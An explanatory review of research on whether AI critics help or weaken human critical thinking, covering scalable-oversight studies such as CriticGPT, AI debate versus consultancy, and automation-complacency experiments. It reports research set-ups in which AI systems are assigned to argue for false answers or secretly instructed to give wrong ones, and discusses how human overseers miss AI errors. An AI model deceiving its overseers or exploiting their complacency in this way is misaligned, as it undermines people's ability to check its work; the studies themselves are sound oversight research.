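# Whether AI critique strengthens or erodes human critical thinking over time

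## What is AI critique, and how would a change in critical thinking show?

AI critique is commentary by an AI system on a claim, an argument or a piece of work. The system, called an AI critic, can point out flaws and generate counterarguments or questions, and a person then decides what to believe or change. Most current critics are large language models, which are programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. People use them on essays, arguments and code, and increasingly on the output of other AI systems.

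Whether AI critique makes people better or worse at thinking for themselves is an open question, and it contains several separate ones. Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with the AI available. Unaided performance is how well the same person does without it, and researchers can measure that before the person uses the AI, minutes after it is removed, or months later. AI critique could raise scores while it is available, lower them shortly afterward, and make no difference months later.

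### The forms a critique can take

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of short texts, and had to distinguish several tasks that people often treat as one. One of their examples is a story about a king called Steve, set in the video game Minecraft, which the summary wrongly places in a medieval kingdom. A model can answer yes or no to whether the summary has a flaw, write a critique saying that the summary should mention the video game, or write a corrected summary. Only the critique gives the reader a reason to examine. The yes or no is a verdict, meaning the AI's stated conclusion as distinct from its reasons, evidence or questions, and the corrected summary is a new answer.

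Saunders and colleagues wanted critics for scalable oversight (also called amplified oversight), a set of methods, often AI-assisted, that let people supervise AI whose work they could not reliably judge alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate between highly capable AI systems among the common approaches. All such approaches that keep a person as judge depend on how well that person judges.

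A short bad argument makes the forms easier to compare. Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* reports one from an experiment on AI feedback. The argument is that violent video games cause aggression, because one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike. This is a hasty generalisation, because one case cannot support a claim about players in general. The AI replies below are invented.

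| Form | What the AI might write | What the person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer supplied (no critique) | "A player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike, but one case cannot show that games cause aggression." | Accept the new version or not |
| Verdict | "This argument is invalid." | Work out why, or take it on trust |
| List of flaws | "One case cannot support a claim about all players. Anger at losing may explain the attack." | Check each flaw against the argument |
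| Counterargument | "Very many people play Counter-Strike and attack nobody, so playing it cannot be enough to cause a stabbing." | Weigh it against the original |
| Arguments for both sides | "For: the attack followed a violent game. Against: one attack tells us little about other players." | Compare the two and decide |
| Question | "If one person who played was aggressive, does it follow that others will be?" | Find the flaw |

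Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026), in *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, define a counterargument as a logical argument that offers a different viewpoint from an existing one. It need not identify an error in the original. Arguments for both sides differ from a one-sided case in who does the selecting. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the two standard set-ups. In "consultancy", a single model argues for one answer and answers a judge's questions, while in "debate", two models argue for opposing answers in front of the judge. The question form comes from Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, whose system turned an explanation into a question and left readers to draw the inference themselves.

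Real products mix these forms of critique freely. A chatbot asked to comment on a draft may well give a verdict, five flaws and a rewrite in one reply, and the rewrite can make the rest unnecessary to read.

Critics also make mistakes. Saunders and colleagues' critique task required the model to object even to a perfect answer, and they needed a separate task to judge whether an objection was any good. Anyone using a critic also has to judge its objections. Doing this badly can lead to overreliance, which means accepting the AI's output when it is wrong and the person would have judged correctly alone.

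### Skill and the willingness to use it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* reduces the many competing definitions to careful thinking directed at a goal. The best-known definition, by the philosopher Robert Ennis, is "reasonable reflective thinking that is focused on deciding what to believe or do" (quoted in the University of Hong Kong's *Defining critical thinking*). Critical thinking involves analysing and evaluating claims and arguments, and includes the willingness to make that effort.

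Critical thinking requires willingness as well as ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is true of any voluntary act, so somebody who habitually jumps to conclusions will not think critically, however able they are. Researchers call this willingness a disposition. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Critical Thinking* reports that when almost 8,000 American students took both a skills test and a dispositions inventory, their scores on the two correlated only weakly. An AI critic could therefore leave a person's skill intact while weakening the habit of using it, and a test of skill alone would not detect the loss.

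### What the measures catch and miss

The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal is among the best-known standardised tests. According to the University of Hong Kong's *Critical thinking assessment*, the standard version is an hour of multiple-choice questions and comes in two supposedly equivalent forms. A researcher can therefore give one form before people use an AI and the other afterwards.

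*Critical Thinking about Critical Thinking Tests*, a textbook chapter, points out that an hour-long, machine-scored test needs short, invented passages with no irony and no demand for background knowledge, so it cannot measure whether someone can find the hidden assumption in a social theory. The chapter also notes that few people get most of a test right by accident, but people get questions wrong for many reasons, such as a hangover, a misread instruction or a grudge against the instructor. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of inability than a high score is of ability, which is a problem for research where a low score would be the alarming result.

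Multiple choice also doesn't show the reasoning behind an answer or whether someone would have thought critically without a prompt, an objection that Adewumi and colleagues take from the psychologist Kelly Ku. Essays show more of the reasoning. Adewumi's team had master's students write counterarguments of at least 300 words to AI-generated arguments, then scored 35 of them for logic, focus and four other qualities. But scoring essays is slow, and assessors disagree about what counts as good critical thinking.

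Experiments on AI feedback more often use a narrower measure, accuracy at spotting flawed arguments. Danry and colleagues, for example, asked 204 people to judge the logical validity of socially divisive statements. This task is close to checking an AI's reasoning and is easy to administer. But someone who has merely become more suspicious will catch more of the flawed statements and also reject more of the sound ones, so accuracy on flawed statements means little without accuracy on sound ones.

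Even real gains may be narrow. The textbook chapter gives the example "If Fred is thin, he is fit; Fred is fit; therefore Fred is thin". Anyone who sees the error will see it again with Joe in place of Fred. But according to the chapter, the same person may not always see it in an argument about an emotional or abstract subject, although the logic is identical. Improvement on new kinds of problems that the assisted practice didn't cover is called transfer, and it matters most for critical thinking because people are supposed to use that skill everywhere.

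The third approach is to ask people about their own thinking. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week. For each of 936 real tasks, the workers said whether they had thought critically and rated how much effort six mental activities, from recall to evaluation, had taken compared with doing them without AI. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the tasks. A survey like this covers ordinary work that laboratory tasks don't resemble. However, Lee and colleagues say that people find it hard to observe critical thinking in themselves, which is why the survey asked about its outward signs. Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI*, add that people differ in what they take the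 term to mean. Effort is also different from skill, so a worker who reports less effort may be letting a skill decline or may be skipping drudgery.

### A study that could settle it

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out most of the necessary design for a related case, AI that helps people check claims. In a version adapted to AI critics, researchers would first test everyone alone to get a baseline. They would then randomly assign people to practise with an AI critic, practise on comparable arguments without AI, or spend the same time on something unrelated. Everyone would then judge new arguments without AI, once straight after practice and again some weeks later.

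Random assignment stops the keenest or weakest thinkers from choosing the AI group. Using new arguments keeps the test from measuring memory of the old ones, and delaying it separates lasting change from a brief warm-up. The group practising without AI matters most, because people usually improve at a task just by doing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test has 20 arguments and the groups average the following scores.

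| | AI critic | Practice without AI | No practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, alone | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| During practice | 17 (with critic) | 14 | – |
| Just after, alone | 13 | 15 | 12 |
| Six weeks later, alone | 13 | 15 | 12 |

The critic group looks splendid during practice, five points up on its baseline and three ahead of the people working alone. Six weeks later it is two points behind them. Trattner's name for the comparison that counts is the Epistemic Transfer Effect, which in simple form is

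*effect = average delayed unaided score after AI practice − average delayed unaided score after the comparison activity.*

The difference is 13 − 15 = −2 when AI critique is compared with practice without AI, and 13 − 12 = +1 when it is compared with no practice. A newspaper could therefore use the same study to report either that AI critics hold back critical thinking or that they improve it.

Trattner pairs this with a "tool-removal cost". If a randomly chosen half of the critic group had kept the critic for the test just after practice and scored 17, while the other half scored 13 without it, the cost would be 4. Trattner concedes that the name is misleading, since the cost measures how much the tool adds at that moment, not whether anyone has lost a skill.

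Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, ran a study with a largely similar design, although their AI revealed parts of the answer instead of critiquing. The 124 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned groups, then alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could give up points for a hint that revealed the correct position of one object. Each hint took few points in one group and many in the other. From the first phase to the last, speed rose by 1.95 correct objects per minute without AI, by 1.66 when hints took many points and by 1.32 when they took few.

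The evidence for that gap is thin, because it passes only a lenient one-sided test. Final accuracy did not differ between the groups, though the people who had had cheap help were slower. The finding about prediction is firmer. When Wu and colleagues used scores from the middle phase to forecast scores in the last one, they overestimated the people who had used the AI and underestimated those who had not. The study had no delayed test, so it is unknown whether any difference lasted.

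### Losing a skill, failing to gain one, ceasing to try

All three groups in that study got faster, so easy access to help did not leave them worse than when they started. The invented critic group also improved, from 12 to 13. In both cases, people gained less than they might have. Deskilling is the loss of an existing ability through lack of practice, and it would show if the critic group fell to, say, 10 while the no-practice group stayed at 12. It is mainly a worry for people who were good at something before the AI arrived, because beginners have little skill to lose. The greater risk for beginners is that they never develop the skill.

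A low score can also come from people who have stopped trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that after 10 to 15 minutes with an AI assistant, people did markedly worse and persisted less once it was taken away. The assistant gave general help with tasks, not critique, but studies of critique face the same problem of interpretation. Someone who gives up on a hard argument after ten seconds scores no better than someone who can't follow it. To tell them apart, a study has to record time spent and questions skipped, and paying participants for correct answers helps.

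### Practice or offloading?

Two hypotheses about AI critics compete, and both are reasonable.

On one view, critique is practice with feedback. A person makes or judges an argument, the critic names a weakness they missed, and next time they look for it. Few people have had a tutor who would do this on demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that teaching has improved critical thinking in experiments, particularly when it included dialogue and mentoring, and a good critic offers something like both. An experiment on AI advice with 628 people, reported in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), provides some direct support. People who saw explanations contrasting the AI's choice with the one a human would probably have made later made better independent decisions than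 people who saw explanations that only justified the AI's choice. The experiment compared two kinds of AI explanation, so it doesn't show that either beats working alone.

On the other view, AI critique is a form of cognitive offloading, in which people hand mental work, here judgement, to an outside aid. People build the skill of finding flaws by finding them, so if the AI does it, they are left only to agree. Learning research, as Trattner summarises it, has found that easier practice can raise performance at the time without producing the strongest retention. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) distinguishes guided, reflective use of generative AI in education, which can support critical thinking, from heavy or unstructured reliance, which moves students from analysing to accepting. Two effects seen with older kinds of automation also give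 reason to expect that people will accept AI critique too readily. Automation complacency is checking a system less because it has usually been right, and automation bias is giving an automated suggestion more weight than the evidence for it deserves.

The hypotheses differ on what people do when they read an AI critique. Someone who tests each objection against the text is practising evaluation, even though the critic found the objection, while someone who just accepts the list is not. The practice view therefore predicts that, on new arguments and after a delay, the critic group will do at least as well as the people who practised alone, and the offloading view predicts that it will do worse. The fair comparison also depends on what the critic replaces. It is practice without AI for a student who would otherwise have argued the point in a seminar, and no practice for someone who would have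 believed the claim about Counter-Strike and scrolled on.

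## Do people judge better while an AI critic is helping?

Assisted performance is the easiest result to measure. Researchers compare people who have an AI critic with people who work alone. Most of these researchers work on scalable oversight, so they wanted to know whether a person with a critic can judge AI output well enough to check or train an AI, not how the critic affected the person afterwards. AI critics clearly help people find flaws, but they have done much less to help people decide which of two answers is true.

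### Finding flaws in summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in summaries, with or without a model's critiques. People with the critiques reported about 50% more flaws. Minor complaints can inflate that count, so a second version of the test is more convincing. In that version, people wrote deliberately misleading summaries, each with a particular flaw in mind. Readers with the critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often than readers without them.

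Saunders and colleagues found that people with help took most of their objections directly from the model's critiques, and that these alone were about as many as unaided readers found in total. For every 100 flaws that readers found alone, readers with help reported about 150, of which about 100 came from the model and 50 were their own. We would expect this pattern if readers with help looked less hard, but it doesn't prove that they did, because they might have spotted some of the model's 100 anyway.

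In the same experiments, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that models' written critiques were catching up with their yes-or-no verdicts as the models grew. A model may therefore detect that something is wrong with a text but fail to describe the flaw, which is a reason to stay careful even when a critic has no objection.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code instead of summaries. They trained their critic, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 called CriticGPT, by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly. To test the critic on code with known bugs, the researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review.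 They also asked the programmers to confirm that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

Other programmers then reviewed the code. They came from the group that OpenAI paid to help train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted for a critique. Raters who didn't know where each review came from preferred the models' reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, the figure was 63%.

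McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor performance mainly to their short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries, and then to the difficulty of some of the bugs. They add that some people could surely outperform the models. But a company that wants thousands of reviews has to hire the programmers who are available.

Some reviewers started with a review already filled in with the model's comments. They kept many of the comments, deleted many others, and less often added their own. Their finished reviews were more thorough than the ones people wrote alone. They caught about as many bugs as the AI critics' own reviews and contained fewer invented ones. The reviewers contributed mainly by removing comments, which is useful because an invented bug can lead a programmer to "fix" code that was fine. It is hard to tell from these comparisons how often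 that happens, since all of the code in them contained a known bug and reviewers with a critic never had the chance to reject a sound program.

### Questions instead of explanations

CriticGPT's critiques pointed out errors directly. In an experiment on divisive statements, Danry and colleagues tested whether asking people questions works better. They compared no feedback, an explanation from the AI, and a question based on the same kind of information.

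Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* reproduces one of the test items. The statement is that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, and the support for it is that Britain's 2010 Equality Bill ended up repealed. The AI asks whether the failure of one bill means that every other government action would fail too. (In reality the bill became law as the Equality Act 2010. The AI's question leaves the false premise alone, because the task was only about logic.)

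People spotted the flawed statements more accurately with the questions than with either the explanations or no feedback. The advantage over explanations is surprising because the AI in this experiment was always correct, so anyone who simply believed its explanations would have got every item right. Evidently people didn't simply believe them, or didn't take them in, and a question made them do enough of the reasoning to see the point for themselves.

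The kind of improvement is less clear. The web page for MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that the questions also made people want more information before making up their minds. That could reflect the willingness to think that forms half of critical thinking, or just suspicion, which a gain on flawed statements alone can't rule out. The question "does it follow?" also somewhat invites the answer no. Because the AI in the experiment never erred, the experiment couldn't show what happens when a critic asks a leading question about an argument that has no flaw.

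### Two AIs arguing, or one

One proposed remedy for one-sided AI critique is to have two AIs debate. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, and each can read what the other has said so far. A judge who knows less than either of them then picks an answer. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an AI arguing for the false answer should usually lose to an equally able opponent.

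In consultancy, the judge questions a single AI with no opponent. Researchers usually assign that AI the false answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it will be right half the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both procedures with human judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as nuclear fusion and planets outside the solar system. One pair is about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned it and so held back an existing market, and the false one is that the United States paid for exploratory research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable. The false statement appeals to people who think nobody ever built a reliable supersonic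 aircraft, and the researchers arranged for roughly half of their judges to start with the relevant false belief.

Each judge picked a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of at most 100 words, while others questioned a single copy over three rounds. Both groups then picked again. Another group read a debate but afterwards answered a different question in the same field. These tests and two experiments on group discussion produced 507 human judgements in total.

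| Carro and colleagues | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

In the debate group, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 went the other way. Chance would rarely produce such a difference (p = .028, after correction for the number of tests). Judges who had started with the false general belief gained most, from 20% right to 44%. Consultancy changed more minds, 34 out of 80, but 16 judges switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. It also raised confidence by sixteen points, more than debate did, without improving accuracy.

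The debate result is still modest. The debate judges finished with 53 right answers out of 92, when random guessing would have given them about 46. They had started ten points behind the consultancy judges, and with groups this small, chance could easily produce the nine-point gap between their final scores. It is safer to conclude that a short debate led misinformed people to correct themselves much more often than it misled others.

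Carro and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their further claim that the benefit carried over to related subtopics. A judge might read the debate about American policy and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy on such questions was 58.4%, up from 50.6% on the questions before the debate, but the final score was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction, with a plausible range of 49% to 67%). The questions before and after also differed, so the second set may have been easier.

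The researchers also cite the judges' nearly equal scores on the related and debated questions. But the groups were small enough that the true difference could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so failing to find a difference is very weak evidence that there isn't one.

Even a solid result here would have shown that people can learn facts from a debate and draw sensible inferences from them, not that their critical thinking had improved. For example, someone who learns from a debate that Concorde carried paying passengers can guess that the supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was carrying some too. A test of transfer would have to give them a debate on an unrelated topic and see whether they judged it better than people who had never read a debate.

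Carro and colleagues put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted each group's majority vote. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Live discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Once people had heard both sides, the more confident ones were more likely to be right. In a pool of judges who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those whose confidence was at least 75. After a consultancy session, by contrast, people whose answers had not improved were more confident than before.

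Carro and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier work on debate. Debate beat consultancy when the AIs had access to a text that the judge couldn't see, but short debates didn't help people with hard reading-comprehension questions. Debate may help mainly when it gives the judge new information. If so, much of the benefit comes from that information, and relatively little from improvement in the judge's reasoning.

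### When the AI is usually right

Unlike a consultant who argues for a falsehood half the time, an ordinary AI assistant argues for whatever answer it has reached and is usually right. Researchers call this set-up open consultancy. It sets a much harder standard for any form of critique, because even someone who knows nothing about the subject can match the AI's accuracy by always agreeing with it.

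Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried twice to beat that standard in *Confirmation bias*. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI, GPT-3.5, had been right on three of each person's four questions when asked directly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They answered each question alone, then questioned the AI freely and answered again. Before the questioning, half also read arguments that the AI had written for each answer.

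People got 55% right alone and 71% with the AI's help. The AI itself got 75%, so they would have done better if they had copied all its answers.

Reading arguments for both sides made no reliable difference to accuracy overall (73% right, against 69% for those who only questioned the AI). But on the questions the AI had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Reading both arguments seems to have helped by making people more cautious about the AI's answer. The average shift would have taken someone who started at fifty-fifty to about 74% sure of that answer after reading both arguments, and to about 83% sure without them.

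Recchia and colleagues tested whether the arguments helped people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones. If they had, people who read them should have moved towards the good answers and held back mainly from the bad ones, but the researchers didn't find this pattern. People who read both sides also gave less accurate probabilities overall, because they hesitated about an AI that was right three times in four. Their hesitation didn't noticeably reduce the number of right answers they gave when the AI was right, though. Somewhat less confidence seems acceptable in exchange for catching more errors, at least where errors have serious consequences.

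Each participant had one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered theirs correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it, so the person only had to agree. But in 40 cases, people caught the AI contradicting itself, worked out the right answer by questioning it from different angles, or did both. The study's instructions had suggested these tactics. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions will not work on an AI that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

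In the second study, people had far more than seven minutes a question. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, a freelancer gave a first estimate, read an answer and its reasoning from GPT-4 (again right 75% of the time), gave a second estimate, researched online without AI for about 20 minutes, and gave a third estimate. A randomly chosen half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer. For a question about translating "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, the list included finding the exact meanings of the two words that differed between the options.

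The list of questions served as a critic of the AI's own work, and it didn't help. People with the list got 73% right, and people without it got 74%. In the first of two waves of participants, those with the list did slightly but reliably worse. Ten people who had only a web browser and no AI also averaged 73%, though two of them beat all 106 people in the main study and two did worse than nearly everyone in it.

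Whether an AI critic has found the flaw probably matters more than whether it asks questions. Questions helped in Danry and colleagues' experiment but not in Recchia and colleagues'. In the first, the AI had already found the flaw and turned it into a question, so answering the question exposed the flaw. In the second, the AI only suggested where to look, and the experts who reviewed its suggestions thought only about 40% were likely to lead a non-expert to anything useful. Working through mostly unhelpful suggestions uses up the 20 minutes available.

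More worryingly, people's confidence shifted towards the AI's answer when they read it, and shifted further after they did their own research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what people already believe. They suggest that people grew surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims.

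The Lojban question shows how easily that can happen. Both translations begin with the same words for "At the funeral, I", and GPT-4 explained those words in its answer. Someone who looked them up would confirm that the AI was right about them, but wouldn't learn which translation was correct. Each true statement in a wrong answer can reassure a person who checks it. Research had some use, since people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, but it was far from the independent check it must have felt like.

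### How a team can win without checking anything

These results were disappointing partly because earlier ones had been encouraging. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with an unreliable AI answered hard multiple-choice questions better than either the people or the AI alone. They credited tactics such as cross-examining the AI. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, longer conversations tended to end in worse answers. People sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

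They suggest that people may have followed a simple rule: answer the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise accept the AI's. Suppose an AI gets 75 questions out of 100 right, and a person knows the answers to 30, including 10 that the AI gets wrong. With this rule, the pair would score 85, ten points more than the AI alone, without the person evaluating any arguments. If a better AI gets 97 right and the person knows only one of the three it misses, the rule adds only one point. It will add nothing once the AI can correctly answer every question the person can.

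The reanalysis doesn't prove that this is what happened. Hard questions produce both long conversations and wrong answers, so the same pattern would appear if cross-examination helped a little and people reserved it for the questions that baffled them. On the experiment's other task, reading comprehension, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy. But the rule could still explain the result whenever a person and an AI together do better than either alone. A study can exclude it only by using questions on which people know almost nothing that the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues used such questions, and the advantage disappeared.

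### Scores with the critic still there

None of these researchers measured lasting skill by taking the critic away and testing the same people again on new material, and some of the study designs ruled that out. Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one debate, so that earlier debates couldn't influence later ones. This made the test of debate clean, but it gave nobody a chance to get better at judging. McAleese and colleagues wanted reviews good enough to train an AI on, and whether the reviewers learned anything from writing them didn't matter for that purpose.

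Recchia and colleagues' second study came closest to measuring learning, perhaps by accident. It ran for weeks, and each freelancer answered 48 questions in random order, giving an estimate on each before seeing the AI's answer. Steady improvement in those first estimates would have been a sign of learning, but the researchers don't report testing for it. The result would have been hard to interpret anyway, because freelancers who spent hours looking up Lojban would have learned some of it regardless of the AI. To isolate the critic's effect, the study would also have needed a large group doing the same research without AI, but it had only ten participants in total.

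The tasks people did with AI help suggest which skills they might have been practising. Reviewers working with CriticGPT mostly kept or deleted comments that were already there. This gave them practice at judging objections, a part of critical thinking that people will need more as AI critics become more common, but much less practice at finding problems in code without any comments to start from. The people who cross-examined GPT-3.5 until it contradicted itself were doing something more demanding, and so, on a smaller scale, were the people who had to answer a question about the Equality Bill. Finding out whether either kind of practice has a lasting effect requires experiments that test people after the help is removed.

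## Why do people stop checking an aid that is usually right?

An AI critic gives people practice at judging arguments only if they keep judging what it tells them. Long before language models existed, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, found that people often stop checking what a machine tells them. Their experiments used cockpit displays and alarms, so they apply to AI critics only by analogy. Newer experiments with chatbots and AI code reviewers are more directly relevant.

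### Watching a machine that works

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described operators of automated industrial plants, whose main remaining job was to watch the controls and step in when something went wrong. She cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but Bainbridge didn't expect operators to notice if the alarms stopped working properly after the system had run acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

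Bainbridge's other objection was that even an operator who never got bored would face "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it. If the operator's judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear why anyone should prefer it to the computer's when they disagree.

Bainbridge relied on argument rather than an experiment. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant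 share of malfunctions, either low or high; for the others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were catching substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than people with the changing one.

When monitoring was people's only task, they caught failures very efficiently, no matter how the routine's reliability varied. Boredom is therefore a poor explanation for why people miss failures when they have other tasks, since watching a display and doing nothing else is more boring. More likely, people with several tasks shifted their attention away from the one that seemed to run well on its own.

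This comparison suggests that people watch more closely when they can't predict how well an aid will perform. It doesn't show that complacency grows with accuracy, because some people with the steady routine had one that was consistently poor. Bainbridge had already advised against making an aid fail now and then on purpose to keep people alert, because operators would then stop trusting the computer.

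### Errors of omission and commission

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students followed a moving target with a joystick while also watching gauges and a map. They had to press the right button when, for example, a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers told the students beforehand that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map never were.

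Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Missing a problem because the aid did not report it is an omission error. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted each one. Following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence, is a commission error.

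Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for students without it, because the aid prevented more errors on the other 88 than it caused. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

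Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Adding "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did adding a second crew member to share the monitoring. Telling students they must check every instruction didn't reliably help either. Explaining the two kinds of error did help. Students given that explanation followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training.

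No remedy reduced omission errors. When the aid fails to announce something, nothing prompts people to check, whereas a wrong instruction at least gives them something specific to check when it appears.

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Training did reduce commission errors by a third in Skitka's study, but the trained students still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects and thought attention was central to both.

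### When a check isn't worth the time

People can stop checking for sensible reasons. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, describe models in which reliance depends on how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. A simple version gives a rule for when to check:

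*(chance the aid is wrong) × (chance of catching the error) × (loss if the error gets through) > cost of checking.*

Suppose a programmer uses an AI to write short pieces of code. Checking a piece takes 2 minutes and catches half of the faulty ones, and an error that gets through takes 100 minutes to deal with later. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 minutes, so it is worth doing. At an error rate of 2%, a check saves only 1 minute, so it is better to skip it. The break-even point is an error rate of 4%.

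A better aid can therefore leave more errors in the finished work. If the aid makes errors in 5% of 1,000 pieces of code, checking is worthwhile, and 25 of the 50 errors get through. At 3%, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the programmer stops and all 30 errors get through. The programmer is still better off, losing an average of 3 minutes per piece instead of 4.5. Someone who depends on the code but gains nothing from the time saved may prefer the less accurate aid, because fewer errors remain.

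The chance of catching an error matters as much as the error rate. If the AI's work is so far beyond the programmer that a check catches only one error in ten, a check is worth just 1 minute even when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. This is an example of the impossible task Bainbridge described. More effort helps only if it raises the chance of catching an error.

The formula leaves out what people learn by checking. With the AI that is wrong 2% of the time, a check takes 1 minute more than it saves, so it makes sense only if the practice is worth that minute. Few people with a deadline will consider the value of practice, because each check improves their skill so little. If AI critique builds critical thinking by getting people to test objections, they will have less and less reason to test them as the AI becomes more accurate.

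It is less certain how well the formula describes real behaviour. Skitka's students thought that nearly a fifth of the aid's instructions were wrong, and they could check one by glancing at a gauge. But they had less reason to look than this suggests, because they were taking part for course credit and pressing a wrong button had almost no consequences for them. A better test would vary the consequences of a mistake.

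### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran that test with generative AI, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short explanation. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. They were also more confident overall than people working alone (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although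 about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". In their study, people opened the AI chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when its answer was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time.

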